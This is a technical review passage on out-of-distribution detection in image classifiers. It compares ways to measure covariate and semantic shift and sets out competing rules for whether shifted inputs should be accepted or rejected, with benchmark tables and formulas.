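When no attribute is available, researchers can compare the features of two collections, such as this month's inputs and the training set. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and measures the distance between average features relative to their usual spread:

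d(P, Q) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖ / √tr(Σ_P)

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the average feature vectors of the old and new data, and tr(Σ_P) is the total variance of the old features. On CIFAR-10-C, the distance grew with each level of brightness. For the bell curve in the earlier example, d equals the new mean, so the row with mean 0.5 has a distance of 0.5.

The choice of features affects d even in that simple setting. In the earlier example of slightly brightened pictures, the same change gives a d of 0.1 when measured over all 3,072 numbers and about 5.5 when measured on the average brightness alone.

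Such a distance measures only the shift in P(x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds a measure of changes in P(y|x) and a bound on the model's error that depends on both shifts. The paper shows that the usual measure of change in P(y|x) is ill-defined when the two datasets cover different inputs. If an input never occurs in training, the training data provide no P(y|x) to compare with the new one. The paper proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples.

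### Separate scores for appearance and meaning

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, tried to measure covariate and semantic shift separately for each input. (They call the second "concept shift", but they mean a change such as dog to cat.) They started from how far a classifier's predicted probabilities P are from the uniform distribution U, which gives all M classes equal probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is:

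KL(U‖P) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/M) Σᵢ zᵢ − log M

The first term always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log M. The whole divergence therefore lies between C(x) − log M and C(x), where C(x) is the largest logit minus the average logit. Each logit is the product of the feature vector h(x) and a weight vector wᵢ, which equals ‖h(x)‖ ‖wᵢ‖ cos φᵢ, with φᵢ the angle between the two vectors. The length of the feature vector is common to all the logits, so it can be taken out:

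C(x) = ‖h(x)‖ · [ maxᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ cos φᵢ − (1/M) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ cos φᵢ ]

Tian and colleagues use the first factor, the length of the feature vector, as the covariate score because they expect unfamiliar styles to activate the network more weakly. They use the factor in brackets as the semantic score because the feature vector of an object from a new class should point less clearly towards any one known class.

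Tian and colleagues tested the scores on CIFAR-10 pictures with increasing motion blur. AUROC rose with severity, but in an ordinary network the semantic score responded more strongly than the covariate score, although only the appearance had changed. They then added two outputs to the network that absorb part of the length and angle, so that what remains varies more from input to input. In the modified network, the covariate score responded more strongly to the blur, as they had intended.

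To test graded semantic shift, the CIFAR-100 classes were divided into ten groups by how close their names were to the CIFAR-10 class names in a model of word meaning. For example, "pickup truck" is close to "truck", while "sunflowers" is far from every class. AUROC rose across the groups for both scores, but it rose more for the semantic score.

The two scores are still far from independent. In the modified network, the covariate score separated CIFAR-10 from corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.77, and from the new classes of CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.89. One therefore cannot tell which kind of shift has occurred from a short feature vector alone. Multiplying the two scores gave the best AUROC in both tests (0.78 and 0.92), which helps detection but loses the distinction between the scores.

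### The IS-OOD benchmark

Long and colleagues built the IS-OOD benchmark in response to the sorites problem described earlier. It grades images from ImageNet-21K by their distance from ImageNet-1K, which has far fewer classes. Each image receives one level for semantic shift and one for covariate shift.

The method multiplies CLIP's feature vector f for an image by an orthogonal matrix W. The first half of the result is the semantic part and the second half is the covariate part. Because W rotates or reflects the vector without changing any distances, the two halves together keep all the information in f.

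Long and colleagues learn W from text, because it is easier to vary one part of a sentence than one part of a photograph. Each training step uses three texts. Suppose A is "a photo of a dog", B is "a sketch of a dog" and C is "a photo of a cat". B differs from A only in style, and C only in meaning. Two triplet losses, which compare distances among the three texts, then train the matrix:

L_sem = d(A_sem, B_sem) − d(A_sem, C_sem) + α

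L_cov = d(A_cov, C_cov) − d(A_cov, B_cov) + α

Here d is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and α sets the desired gap. Lowering the first loss brings the two dogs together in the semantic half and pushes the cat away. Lowering the second brings the two photos together in the covariate half and pushes the sketch away. A third loss, ‖WᵀW − I‖², keeps W orthogonal. CLIP places matching texts and images close together, so Long and colleagues learn W from text and then apply it to images. They call the method LAID (Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition).

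The split was checked by using each half alone to classify ImageNet-1K photographs. The full CLIP features gave an accuracy of 70.1%, the semantic half 67.5% and the covariate half 7.3%. The semantic half therefore holds most of the information about meaning, but the covariate half holds some too, since its accuracy is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

The degree of semantic shift is the distance from the test image's semantic half to the nearest semantic half in ImageNet-1K, and the degree of covariate shift is measured the same way with the other half. In practice, Long and colleagues use the tenth-nearest image, so that one odd training image cannot determine the result. They divide each scale into eight levels, which gives a grid of 64 subsets containing 11.6 million images in total.

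The images are spread very unevenly across the grid. The subset with the lowest level on both scales has 472,201 images, while the subset with the lowest semantic level and the highest covariate level has none. Long and colleagues left out subsets with too few images. Of the 43,793 images at the highest covariate level, 38,703 are also at the highest semantic level, so results for extreme styles come mostly from images of very unfamiliar things.

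A synthetic set called Syn-IS was made to fill the gaps. Its prompts combine ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style descriptions, such as "watercolor" and "papercut", and were sorted into the same kind of grid. An image generator produced 5,000 pictures for each of the 64 subsets. The levels come from the prompts, so a picture may be at the wrong level if the generator followed its prompt poorly.

#### Results on real and generated images

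The benchmark uses two numbers to describe how a detector's AUROC changes with the level of shift. Let xᵢ be the AUROC in percentage points at level i, averaged over the levels of the other scale. The correlation is the Pearson correlation between xᵢ and i, so it is near 1 if detection improves steadily and near −1 if it worsens steadily. The sensitivity is the steepness of the best-fitting straight line, ignoring its sign:

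sensitivity = | Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(i − ī) / Σᵢ (i − ī)² |

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. KNN below is the nearest-neighbour score described earlier. ODIN, DICE, ASH and RankFeat modify the input, the weights or the features before computing a score from the logits, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. A sensitivity of 5 means that AUROC changes by about 0.05 per level.

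| Detector | Semantic sensitivity, real | Semantic sensitivity, Syn-IS | Covariate correlation, real | Covariate correlation, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.59 | 2.33 | −0.96 | 0.36 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 2.71 | −0.63 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 2.71 | −0.91 | 0.99 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 2.85 | −0.49 | −0.85 |
| KNN | 6.64 | 3.30 | −0.93 | 0.92 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 2.96 | −0.88 | −0.41 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.51 | −0.94 |
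| ASH | 5.56 | 3.52 | −0.89 | 0.92 |

On real images, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. KNN was the most sensitive by AUROC, and ASH by FPR@95. GradNorm and RankFeat changed much less. Long and colleagues suggest that these two may rely on low-level features that CLIP does not extract. This is less certain for GradNorm, because its semantic sensitivity rose to 2.85 on synthetic images, higher than MSP's.

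Covariate shift had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the dataset. As the covariate level rose, seven of the eight detectors became worse at rejecting new classes on real images, but five became better on Syn-IS. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to how drastic the change of style is. ImageNet-21K contains few styles that are foreign to ImageNet-1K, and a moderate change of style mainly makes the object harder to recognise, which hides the evidence that its class is new. Detectors reject a picture in a style as drastic as papercut because the style itself is conspicuous.

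This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others, because Syn-IS differs from the real images in more than style. Long and colleagues note that detectors can partly recognise generated images as such, and that generated images more often contain a single object. The reversal also varies in size. On Syn-IS, AUROC rose by about 0.029 per covariate level for Mahalanobis distance but by only 0.002 for MSP, so for MSP the change of sign matters little in practice.

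### Describing a shift with several numbers

Two numbers per image may still be too few to identify the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that energy and Mahalanobis scores rank different kinds of unusual input in much the same order. For example, flipped CIFAR-10 pictures scored closest to typical ones, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored further away. The scores for different kinds overlapped heavily, so a single score could show that an input was unusual but not why.

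The paper's method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds noise to an input at several strengths, removes it with the model, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions at each strength. The comparison uses pixel error, SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and texture), differences in a network's features, the stability of internal representations, and histograms of texture and frequency. With N noise strengths and M measures, DISC produces a list of N × M numbers for each input.

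In the main test, a small network learned from labelled examples to name the source of an unusual input. With ImageNet as the training data, it identified the source 62% of the time using DISC and 34% of the time using the scores of ten standard detectors together. With CIFAR-10, the results were almost the same (71.3% and 70.8%). Much of the benefit there seems to come from using many scores at once, which doesn't require a diffusion model. DISC also takes more computation than a standard detector. The test concerns the kind of shift, so it does not establish that DISC's numbers grow steadily with severity.

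### How the feature space affects the measurement

The study of natural attributes provides evidence that a degree of shift depends on the model's features as well as the image. When Park and colleagues retrained their face classifier with a loss that pushes the two classes further apart, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for one-year-olds rose from 0.51 to 0.90. The photographs and the formula were the same, and only the features had changed.

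Networks trained to recognise objects also learn to ignore some visible changes. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) compared three measures of image similarity on ImageNet-C. One of them, LPIPS, which uses a classifier's features, reacted less to fog than the other two, although people could see even the lightest fog at a glance. A dog is still recognisable in fog, so ignoring the fog can help a classifier label the image correctly. To detect such changes, DISC includes texture and frequency measures that involve no learning.

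CLIP may have similar blind spots, and its features can also register corruption as a change of meaning. When Long and colleagues classified images using only the semantic half of CLIP's features, accuracy was 67.5% on uncorrupted photographs and 43.1% on the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. The correct labels were the same, so the corruption must have altered the half that is supposed to represent meaning. A heavily blurred photograph of a dog could therefore receive a high semantic level in IS-OOD even though it still shows a dog.

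*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* instead defines semantic and covariate shift without a learned network. It separates each image into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and areas of colour, and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. Under covariate shift, the fine detail changes for a given broad layout, while the distribution of layouts stays the same. This definition suits slight blur and noise. However, changing the brightness of a whole picture changes its lowest frequency, so the definition would count dusk as a semantic shift.

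Mukhoti considers it difficult to capture visual and semantic similarity in a single distance, and measures them separately. The visual measure is LPIPS. The semantic measure uses several classifiers trained on the same classes, and is high when their predictions for an image are each confident but differ. It therefore depends on the training labels, whereas the distances in IS-OOD do not. If every dog breed in ImageNet-1K were relabelled "dog", an unseen breed would keep the same semantic level in IS-OOD, because the images and their CLIP features would be unchanged. Yet in the later experiment by Long and colleagues, merging breeds in this way made unseen breeds almost undetectable.

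## Should a changed input from a known class be accepted or rejected?

A measure of severity can rank photographs of a dog from slightly to badly blurred, but it doesn't determine which of them a detector should reject. Two common rules for deciding this don't depend on the deployed model. One rejects every covariate-shifted input because it differs from the training data, and the other accepts every such input because its class is unchanged, as when a blurred photograph still shows a dog.

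### Rejecting every shifted input

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu et al. (2020) treated new classes and changes of appearance as two kinds of shift and found that they differ considerably in how hard they are to detect. In *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*, Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang (2022) argued for detecting changes of appearance. Classifiers often fail on unfamiliar styles, so someone who receives the label "horse" for a sketch would benefit from knowing that the training data contained only photographs. Gokhale and colleagues present this warning as a complement to generalisation, so a model could give both a label and a warning.

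Their detector mixes the test picture x with a training picture xᵢ, pixel by pixel:

x̂ = ε·xᵢ + (1 − ε)·x

It raises ε from 0 to 0.2 in four steps, repeats this with 16 training pictures and averages the predictions at each step. The score is the area under the curve that plots the probability of the class originally predicted for x against ε. This probability should fall less for a familiar picture than for an unfamiliar one.

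Gokhale and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in one style and tested whether detectors could flag pictures of the same classes in other styles, such as cartoons and sketches. MSP did better than energy, ODIN and GradNorm on all three image benchmarks, although earlier work had found those three scores better than MSP at detecting new classes. A fourth test used a model trained on Yelp reviews and measured how well detectors flagged reviews from three other websites. The new method had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for MSP, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of Yelp reviews, it also accepted 79% of reviews from the other sites.

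One of the image benchmarks, a set of coloured digits, shows a problem with rejecting every changed input. Two of its domains differ in how strongly colour correlates with the digit (+90 in one and +80 in the other). A picture from one domain could just as well have come from the other, so a detector has little to find in a single picture, and there is little reason to reject it.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts sketches of the ImageNet-1K classes as inputs to reject. The BROAD benchmark from *Expecting The Unexpected* requires detectors to catch five types of shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual reason, that covariate shift can make a network's output unreliable. This justifies rejecting the inputs on which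 the output is unreliable, but it doesn't justify rejecting a photograph after one barely visible step of blur.

### Accepting every shifted input

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that existing benchmarks either left out shifted inputs or counted them as OOD. They argued that both practices contradict machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training distribution. They proposed full-spectrum detection, in which a detector should accept both ordinary and covariate-shifted ID inputs and reject only inputs from new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) takes the same position, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to classify shifted inputs.

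Zhang and colleagues adopted full-spectrum detection in OpenOOD v1.5 for two reasons. First, a person sorting pictures into dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Second, a system usually withholds its answer when the detector rejects an input, so rejecting shifted inputs also discards the correct answers that a robust classifier would have given.

Existing detectors did badly when they also had to accept shifted images. One benchmark by Yang, Zhou and Liu used a small network trained to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. The shifted inputs were handwritten digits from another collection and photographs of house numbers. The inputs to reject included notMNIST, a set of letters whose plain backgrounds resemble those of MNIST. OpenOOD v1.5 added three sets of shifted images to ImageNet-1K: corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, artistic renditions, and a newly collected set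 of ordinary photographs. The table gives AUROC before and after the shifted images were added.

| Test | Detector | Ordinary ID only | Shifted ID added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST against letters | MSP | 0.888 | 0.325 |
| MNIST against letters | Energy | 0.997 | 0.255 |
| MNIST against letters | Mahalanobis | 0.884 | 0.791 |
| MNIST against letters | SEM | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | MSP | 0.760 | 0.608 |
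| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |

An AUROC of 0.255 is far worse than guessing. Shifted digits made up 78% of the digits to accept. If every image counts equally, a shifted digit must have had a more typical energy score than a letter only about 4% of the time.

Yang, Zhou and Liu also found that the original test, without shifted digits, hardly required a detector to recognise digits. They built a score from the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, which mostly record the style of a picture. This score alone separated MNIST from the letters with an AUROC of 0.998.

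Their own detector, SEM, subtracts the influence of style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) is the density of the top-layer features and p(xₙ) is the density of the first-layer statistics. If meaning and style are independent, the SEM score reflects only meaning. SEM performed well on the shifted digits, but style can also be useful evidence. In a benchmark based on chest X-rays from several hospitals, SEM separated the X-rays from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of only 0.525, compared with 0.771 for Mahalanobis distance.

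On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10%. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and uses both groups and classes for detection, had the smallest drop. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still used the benchmark to compare several methods that adjust a network's activations before scoring, and ASH did best on the full-spectrum tests.

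The study that recommends detecting covariate shift because it makes outputs unreliable also took some of its test images from OpenOOD v1.5, but counted them as inputs to reject. A detector that rejects most of these images would score well on that test and badly on the full-spectrum one, so its score depends partly on whether the tester thinks such images should be accepted or rejected.

The full-spectrum results also weaken the argument that rejecting shifted images discards correct answers. The ImageNet-1K classifier's accuracy on the inputs that should be accepted fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when shifted images were included, so rejecting a shifted image often discards a wrong answer.

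### Artefacts that make the task ill-posed

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, reply that accepting every shifted input is unsuitable for high-risk uses such as medicine. They describe covariate shift as a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task ill-posed, because the image no longer contains enough information for a reliable answer. Ink drawn across a mole could hide the features that distinguish a malignant mole from a benign one. The possible labels are the same as before, but the image would give no basis for a confident answer, and even a correct label could be a coincidence. Anthony and colleagues would therefore reject the image. Training on every such artefact is often impractical, partly because privacy rules limit the collection of medical images.

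Researchers trained classifiers on images without ink, rulers or colour charts to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink. These drops are large enough to matter in a clinic, but they are averages, so the classifiers may still have labelled many inked images correctly using relevant features. The test nevertheless counts every inked image as an input to reject.

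A supporter of full-spectrum detection could answer that an image too damaged to identify is no longer a case of covariate shift, so the detector may reject it. Applying this rule would require separating the recognisable images from the rest. OpenOOD v1.5 samples ImageNet-C evenly across its five severity levels, so about a fifth of its corrupted images come from level 5, which SwordBench excludes as too damaged. The full-spectrum test therefore requires detectors to accept some images that may be too damaged to identify.

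Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal boundary between shifts a model should handle and shifts it should reject. For their study, they specified in advance which artefacts to detect. A hospital cannot do this for artefacts it has never encountered. Other researchers choose which inputs to reject based on the deployed model's errors.

### Why training for detection can harm generalisation

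Suppose developers agree that a model should classify shifted inputs correctly and reject new classes. Training it for the second task can make it worse at the first. One common way to improve new-class detection is outlier exposure, which adds a collection of miscellaneous images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them:

loss = L_CE(training inputs) + λ · L_reg(outliers)

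L_CE is the usual classification loss, and λ weights the penalty. L_reg is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the K classes and the model's prediction. It reaches its minimum, log K, when the model gives every class the same probability.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that this uncertainty spreads to shifted inputs from known classes. Their main theorem sets a lower limit on the model's average loss on such inputs:

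loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 · √(L_reg − log K) − 2d

In the theorem, L_reg is the average penalty on the new-class inputs in the test. C is a constant that depends on the type of model and the two input distributions. The distance d is the largest amount by which the disagreement between two models of that type on the shifted inputs can exceed their disagreement on the new-class inputs.

To see the role of d, we can compare the trained model with one that gives every class equal probability. If outlier exposure works, the two models nearly agree on new classes. If d is also small, they can't disagree much on shifted inputs either, so the trained model must be unsure about blurred dogs as well as foxes. In the formula, successful training brings the square root close to zero, which raises the lower limit to nearly C − 2d.

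The theorem implies little when d is large. Zhang, Feng and colleagues consider a small d realistic because new classes are so diverse that some of their images will resemble shifted images of known classes. But d compares the two whole distributions, so a few similar images would not make it small. The theorem also concerns loss, which can be high even when the predicted label is correct. For example, if a ten-class model is shown a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 11% and every other class slightly less than 10%, it labels the image correctly, but its loss is close to that of guessing.

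Energy-based training has a similar effect, although it doesn't explicitly train for uniform predictions. It raises the energy of outliers by lowering their logits, and each logit's contribution to the update is proportional to its softmax probability. The largest logit therefore contributes most, so the prediction tends to flatten.

#### Results on noisy images

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 classifiers, using small versions of ImageNet pictures as outliers during training. The shifted inputs were CIFAR-10 test pictures with added Gaussian noise, and the new classes came from six other datasets. POEM and SCONE also train with outliers, and SCONE was designed specifically to balance detection and generalisation. Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose DUL as the remedy.

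| Method | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, noisy pictures | FPR@95, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy-based training | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| SCONE | 96.0% | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, so a test on clean pictures alone would not have shown the drop.

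The loss in accuracy depended on the weight of the penalty. In a separate set of runs, the smallest weight tested for outlier exposure reduced FPR@95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error rate on noisy pictures from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced FPR@95 only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%. The lightest penalty therefore gave about 90% of the heaviest one's gain in detection, with about 45% of its loss in accuracy. With energy-based training, the smallest weight reduced FPR@95 from 20.6% to 14.7% without reducing accuracy.

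Detectors that leave the classifier unchanged don't reduce its accuracy. The original network has 87.4% accuracy on noisy pictures whether the detector uses MSP, energy or Mahalanobis scores. Methods that adjust activations after training can change the predictions, but *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that they kept average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C about the same. They may still reject shifted inputs that the classifier gets right, as the full-spectrum results suggest.

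#### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) uses a network that outputs a positive number αₖ for each class instead of a logit. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is its mean under this distribution, which equals αₖ divided by the sum of all the α values.

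If the outputs for "dog" and "cat" are 9 and 1, the predicted probability of "dog" is 90%. Outputs of 90 and 10 give the same prediction, but the distribution is concentrated much more tightly around 90%. A wider spread can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar without lowering the predicted probability. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the uncertainty expressed by the spread "distributional uncertainty".

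DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with a loss that, for a single outlier, has the form:

loss = L_CE + λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p‖p₀)

The second term increases the spread h on outliers until h exceeds its original value, h₀, by a margin m. The third term keeps the predicted probabilities p close to the original ones, p₀. Ordinary outlier exposure lacks this term, so it can reduce its penalty only by making the predictions less certain.

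On CIFAR-10, DUL kept the original network's accuracy on noisy pictures and came close to the best detection results. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on noisy pictures from 56.0% to 45.5%, while DUL kept it at 56.3% with a lower FPR@95 (12.5% against 22.3%). Adding the third term to energy-based training on CIFAR-10 also restored accuracy, to 87.5%, with an FPR@95 of 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure restored accuracy too, but raised FPR@95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, evidently because outlier exposure relied on the uncertain predictions that the third term prevents.

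The conflict was much weaker on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Every method's accuracy on noisy pictures was within two points of the original classifier's 74.8%. Training with outliers also improved detection much less. DUL had an FPR@95 of 49.1%, compared with 51.9% for the plain energy score on the original classifier.

These main comparisons used only one shift, Gaussian noise. They measured whether the classifier labels noisy pictures correctly, but not whether the detector accepts them. A system could therefore label a noisy picture of a dog correctly and still reject it, which would count as a failure in full-spectrum detection.

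#### Outlier exposure under other shifts

Li and colleagues found the same conflict when they trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure, using pictures from 597 other classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class datasets, but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It reduced accuracy by over 10% on several kinds of covariate shift, and also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

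Li and colleagues conclude that developers should choose deliberately between generalisation and detection. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, they expect many users to prefer a model that handles the changed inputs to one that only flags them. They also note that researchers design network architectures and training data to keep predictions stable under such changes, so the predictions are a poor signal that the inputs have changed.

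Some training methods can improve both accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes. AugMix trains a classifier on randomly altered copies of its training images, which keep their original labels. In OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum test, where shifted images from known classes should be accepted, AugMix raised accuracy on known-class images from 54.4% to 57.5%. It also raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with stored patterns from the training data, from 0.612 to 0.697. This was the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum comparison, but SHE still rated a new-class image as more typical than a known-class one about 30% of the time.

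## Should the boundary follow the deployed model's errors?

One classifier may misclassify a blurred photograph of a dog that another classifies correctly. Accepting all covariate-shifted inputs ignores this difference, as does rejecting them all. A third rule is to accept the inputs that the deployed model classifies correctly and reject those it misclassifies. The acceptable amount of blur then depends on the model, and nobody has to choose a severity cut-off.

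### The model-specific framework

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, set out this rule for image classifiers. Let f be the classifier and y the correct label of an input x, which may be a class that f never learned. Each input receives a second label, z, which states what the detector should do with it:

z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y, and z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

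The detector has no access to y or z. It accepts or rejects each input by its score, and the tester checks this decision against z. An input from a new class always has z = −1, because the correct answer is not among the labels that f can give. Test inputs therefore fall into five groups:

| Group | z | If every shifted input is rejected | If every shifted input is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID, classified correctly | +1 | accept | accept |
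| Ordinary ID, classified wrongly | −1 | accept | accept |
| Covariate-shifted, classified correctly | +1 | reject | accept |
| Covariate-shifted, classified wrongly | −1 | reject | accept |
| New class | −1 | reject | reject |

Rejecting every shifted input agrees with z if the classifier is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong on shifted ones, while accepting every shifted input agrees with z if it is always right on both. Averly and Chao therefore treat the two older rules as special cases of their own that build in these assumptions about the classifier. Unlike most OOD tests, their framework also rejects ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It combines the two tasks that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested separately in 2016 and adds covariate shift.

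### Evidence against the two extremes

To check the built-in assumptions, Averly and Chao tested classifiers on four sets of shifted images whose classes all belong to ImageNet-1K. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by a similar procedure about a decade later. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, ImageNet-Sketch sketches, and ImageNet-A photographs selected because a classifier had confidently mislabelled them. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. "Accepted" is the share of shifted images that MSP accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

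| Shifted images | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 75.8% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 59.6% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 91.2% |

Rejecting all of ImageNet-R would discard the 36.2% of images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, or the 87.7% that CLIP does. Accepting all of it would give wrong answers on 63.8% of images with ResNet-50 and 12.3% with CLIP. Rejecting everything is also hard with MSP, which accepts 71.6% of ImageNet-R with ResNet-50. With CLIP it accepts 96.1%, slightly more than the 95% of ordinary photographs it accepts. A classifier that stays accurate when the style changes also tends to stay confident, so MSP detects few of the changed images.

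By the same figures, MSP is a poor error detector at this threshold. It accepts 96.1% of ImageNet-R images, but CLIP classifies only 87.7% correctly, so at least 8.4% of the images are errors that MSP accepts. That is at least two-thirds of CLIP's errors. For ResNet-50, MSP accepts at least 55% of the errors. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 gets every image wrong and MSP accepts 81.5% of them, because the images were selected for confident mistakes and MSP measures only confidence.

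These datasets differ in the kind and severity of shift. ImageNetV2 also involves time, but it compares two dates and does not track gradual change between them.

### Which detectors find errors

Averly and Chao compared five detectors on several classifiers. MSP was the best at separating ordinary photographs that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and it was generally the best at this on shifted images too. The hardest part was accepting correctly classified shifted images while rejecting misclassified ordinary ones, which MSP did much better than the energy score. No detector was consistently the best at rejecting new classes.

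They also report that errors on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate on those images, which would mean that generalisation and detection improve together. Part of this relation is arithmetic. Their measure for shifted images is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that the classifier got right) with recall (the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted):

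F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy a, so its F1 score is 2a/(1 + a). On ImageNet-R, this score is 0.53 with ResNet-50 and 0.93 with CLIP, even though the detector identifies no errors. The evidence from ordinary photographs is better, because Averly and Chao measured detection with the false positive rate, which does not depend on how common errors are. There too, more accurate classifiers mostly made errors that were easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included heavier data augmentation and softened labels. It was more accurate than many of the other classifiers, but its errors were harder to detect.

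*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) tested the framework on shifts made with a real camera. The researchers displayed photographs on a screen in a dark room and rephotographed them under 54 combinations of lighting, sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Detector scores for these pictures spanned the whole range between typical photographs and new classes, so treating them all as ID or all as OOD would cause many mistakes. Average scores from the older detectors, MSP and ODIN, roughly followed the classifier's accuracy across settings. The newer ViM rated pictures as more typical when accuracy approached zero and accepted many that the classifier had mislabelled. Yet ViM was the best of the five detectors at rejecting new classes. The researchers suggest that years of work on detecting new classes may have made detectors worse at handling covariate shift.

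Most tests still measure the two abilities separately. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluating a whole system on ID and OOD inputs together is more realistic but under-explored.

### Out-of-model-scope detection

A year before Averly and Chao, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed nearly the same rule for monitors in safety-critical systems. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

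D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer. Out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting inputs outside D_f and accepting those inside it. In this report's terms, it is failure detection on any kind of input. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for this task, based on the belief that a model answers correctly on exactly the inputs its training data cover.

In one example, they brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures by factors of 2, 3 and 4, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. They ask whether pictures at factor 2 should count as OOD when the network still labels four out of five correctly.

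Suppose a tester answers yes, and a detector recognises brightened pictures perfectly. The test contains 10,000 original pictures and one brightened copy of each. The detector accepts all the originals, including the 630 that the network gets wrong, and rejects all the copies, including those that the network gets right. From the accuracies above, its record as an error detector would be:

| Brightness factor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of rejected pictures that were errors |
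|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% |

Perfect OOD detection is least useful for the mildest shift (factor 2). It misses about a quarter of the model's errors, and four-fifths of the pictures it rejects had correct predictions.

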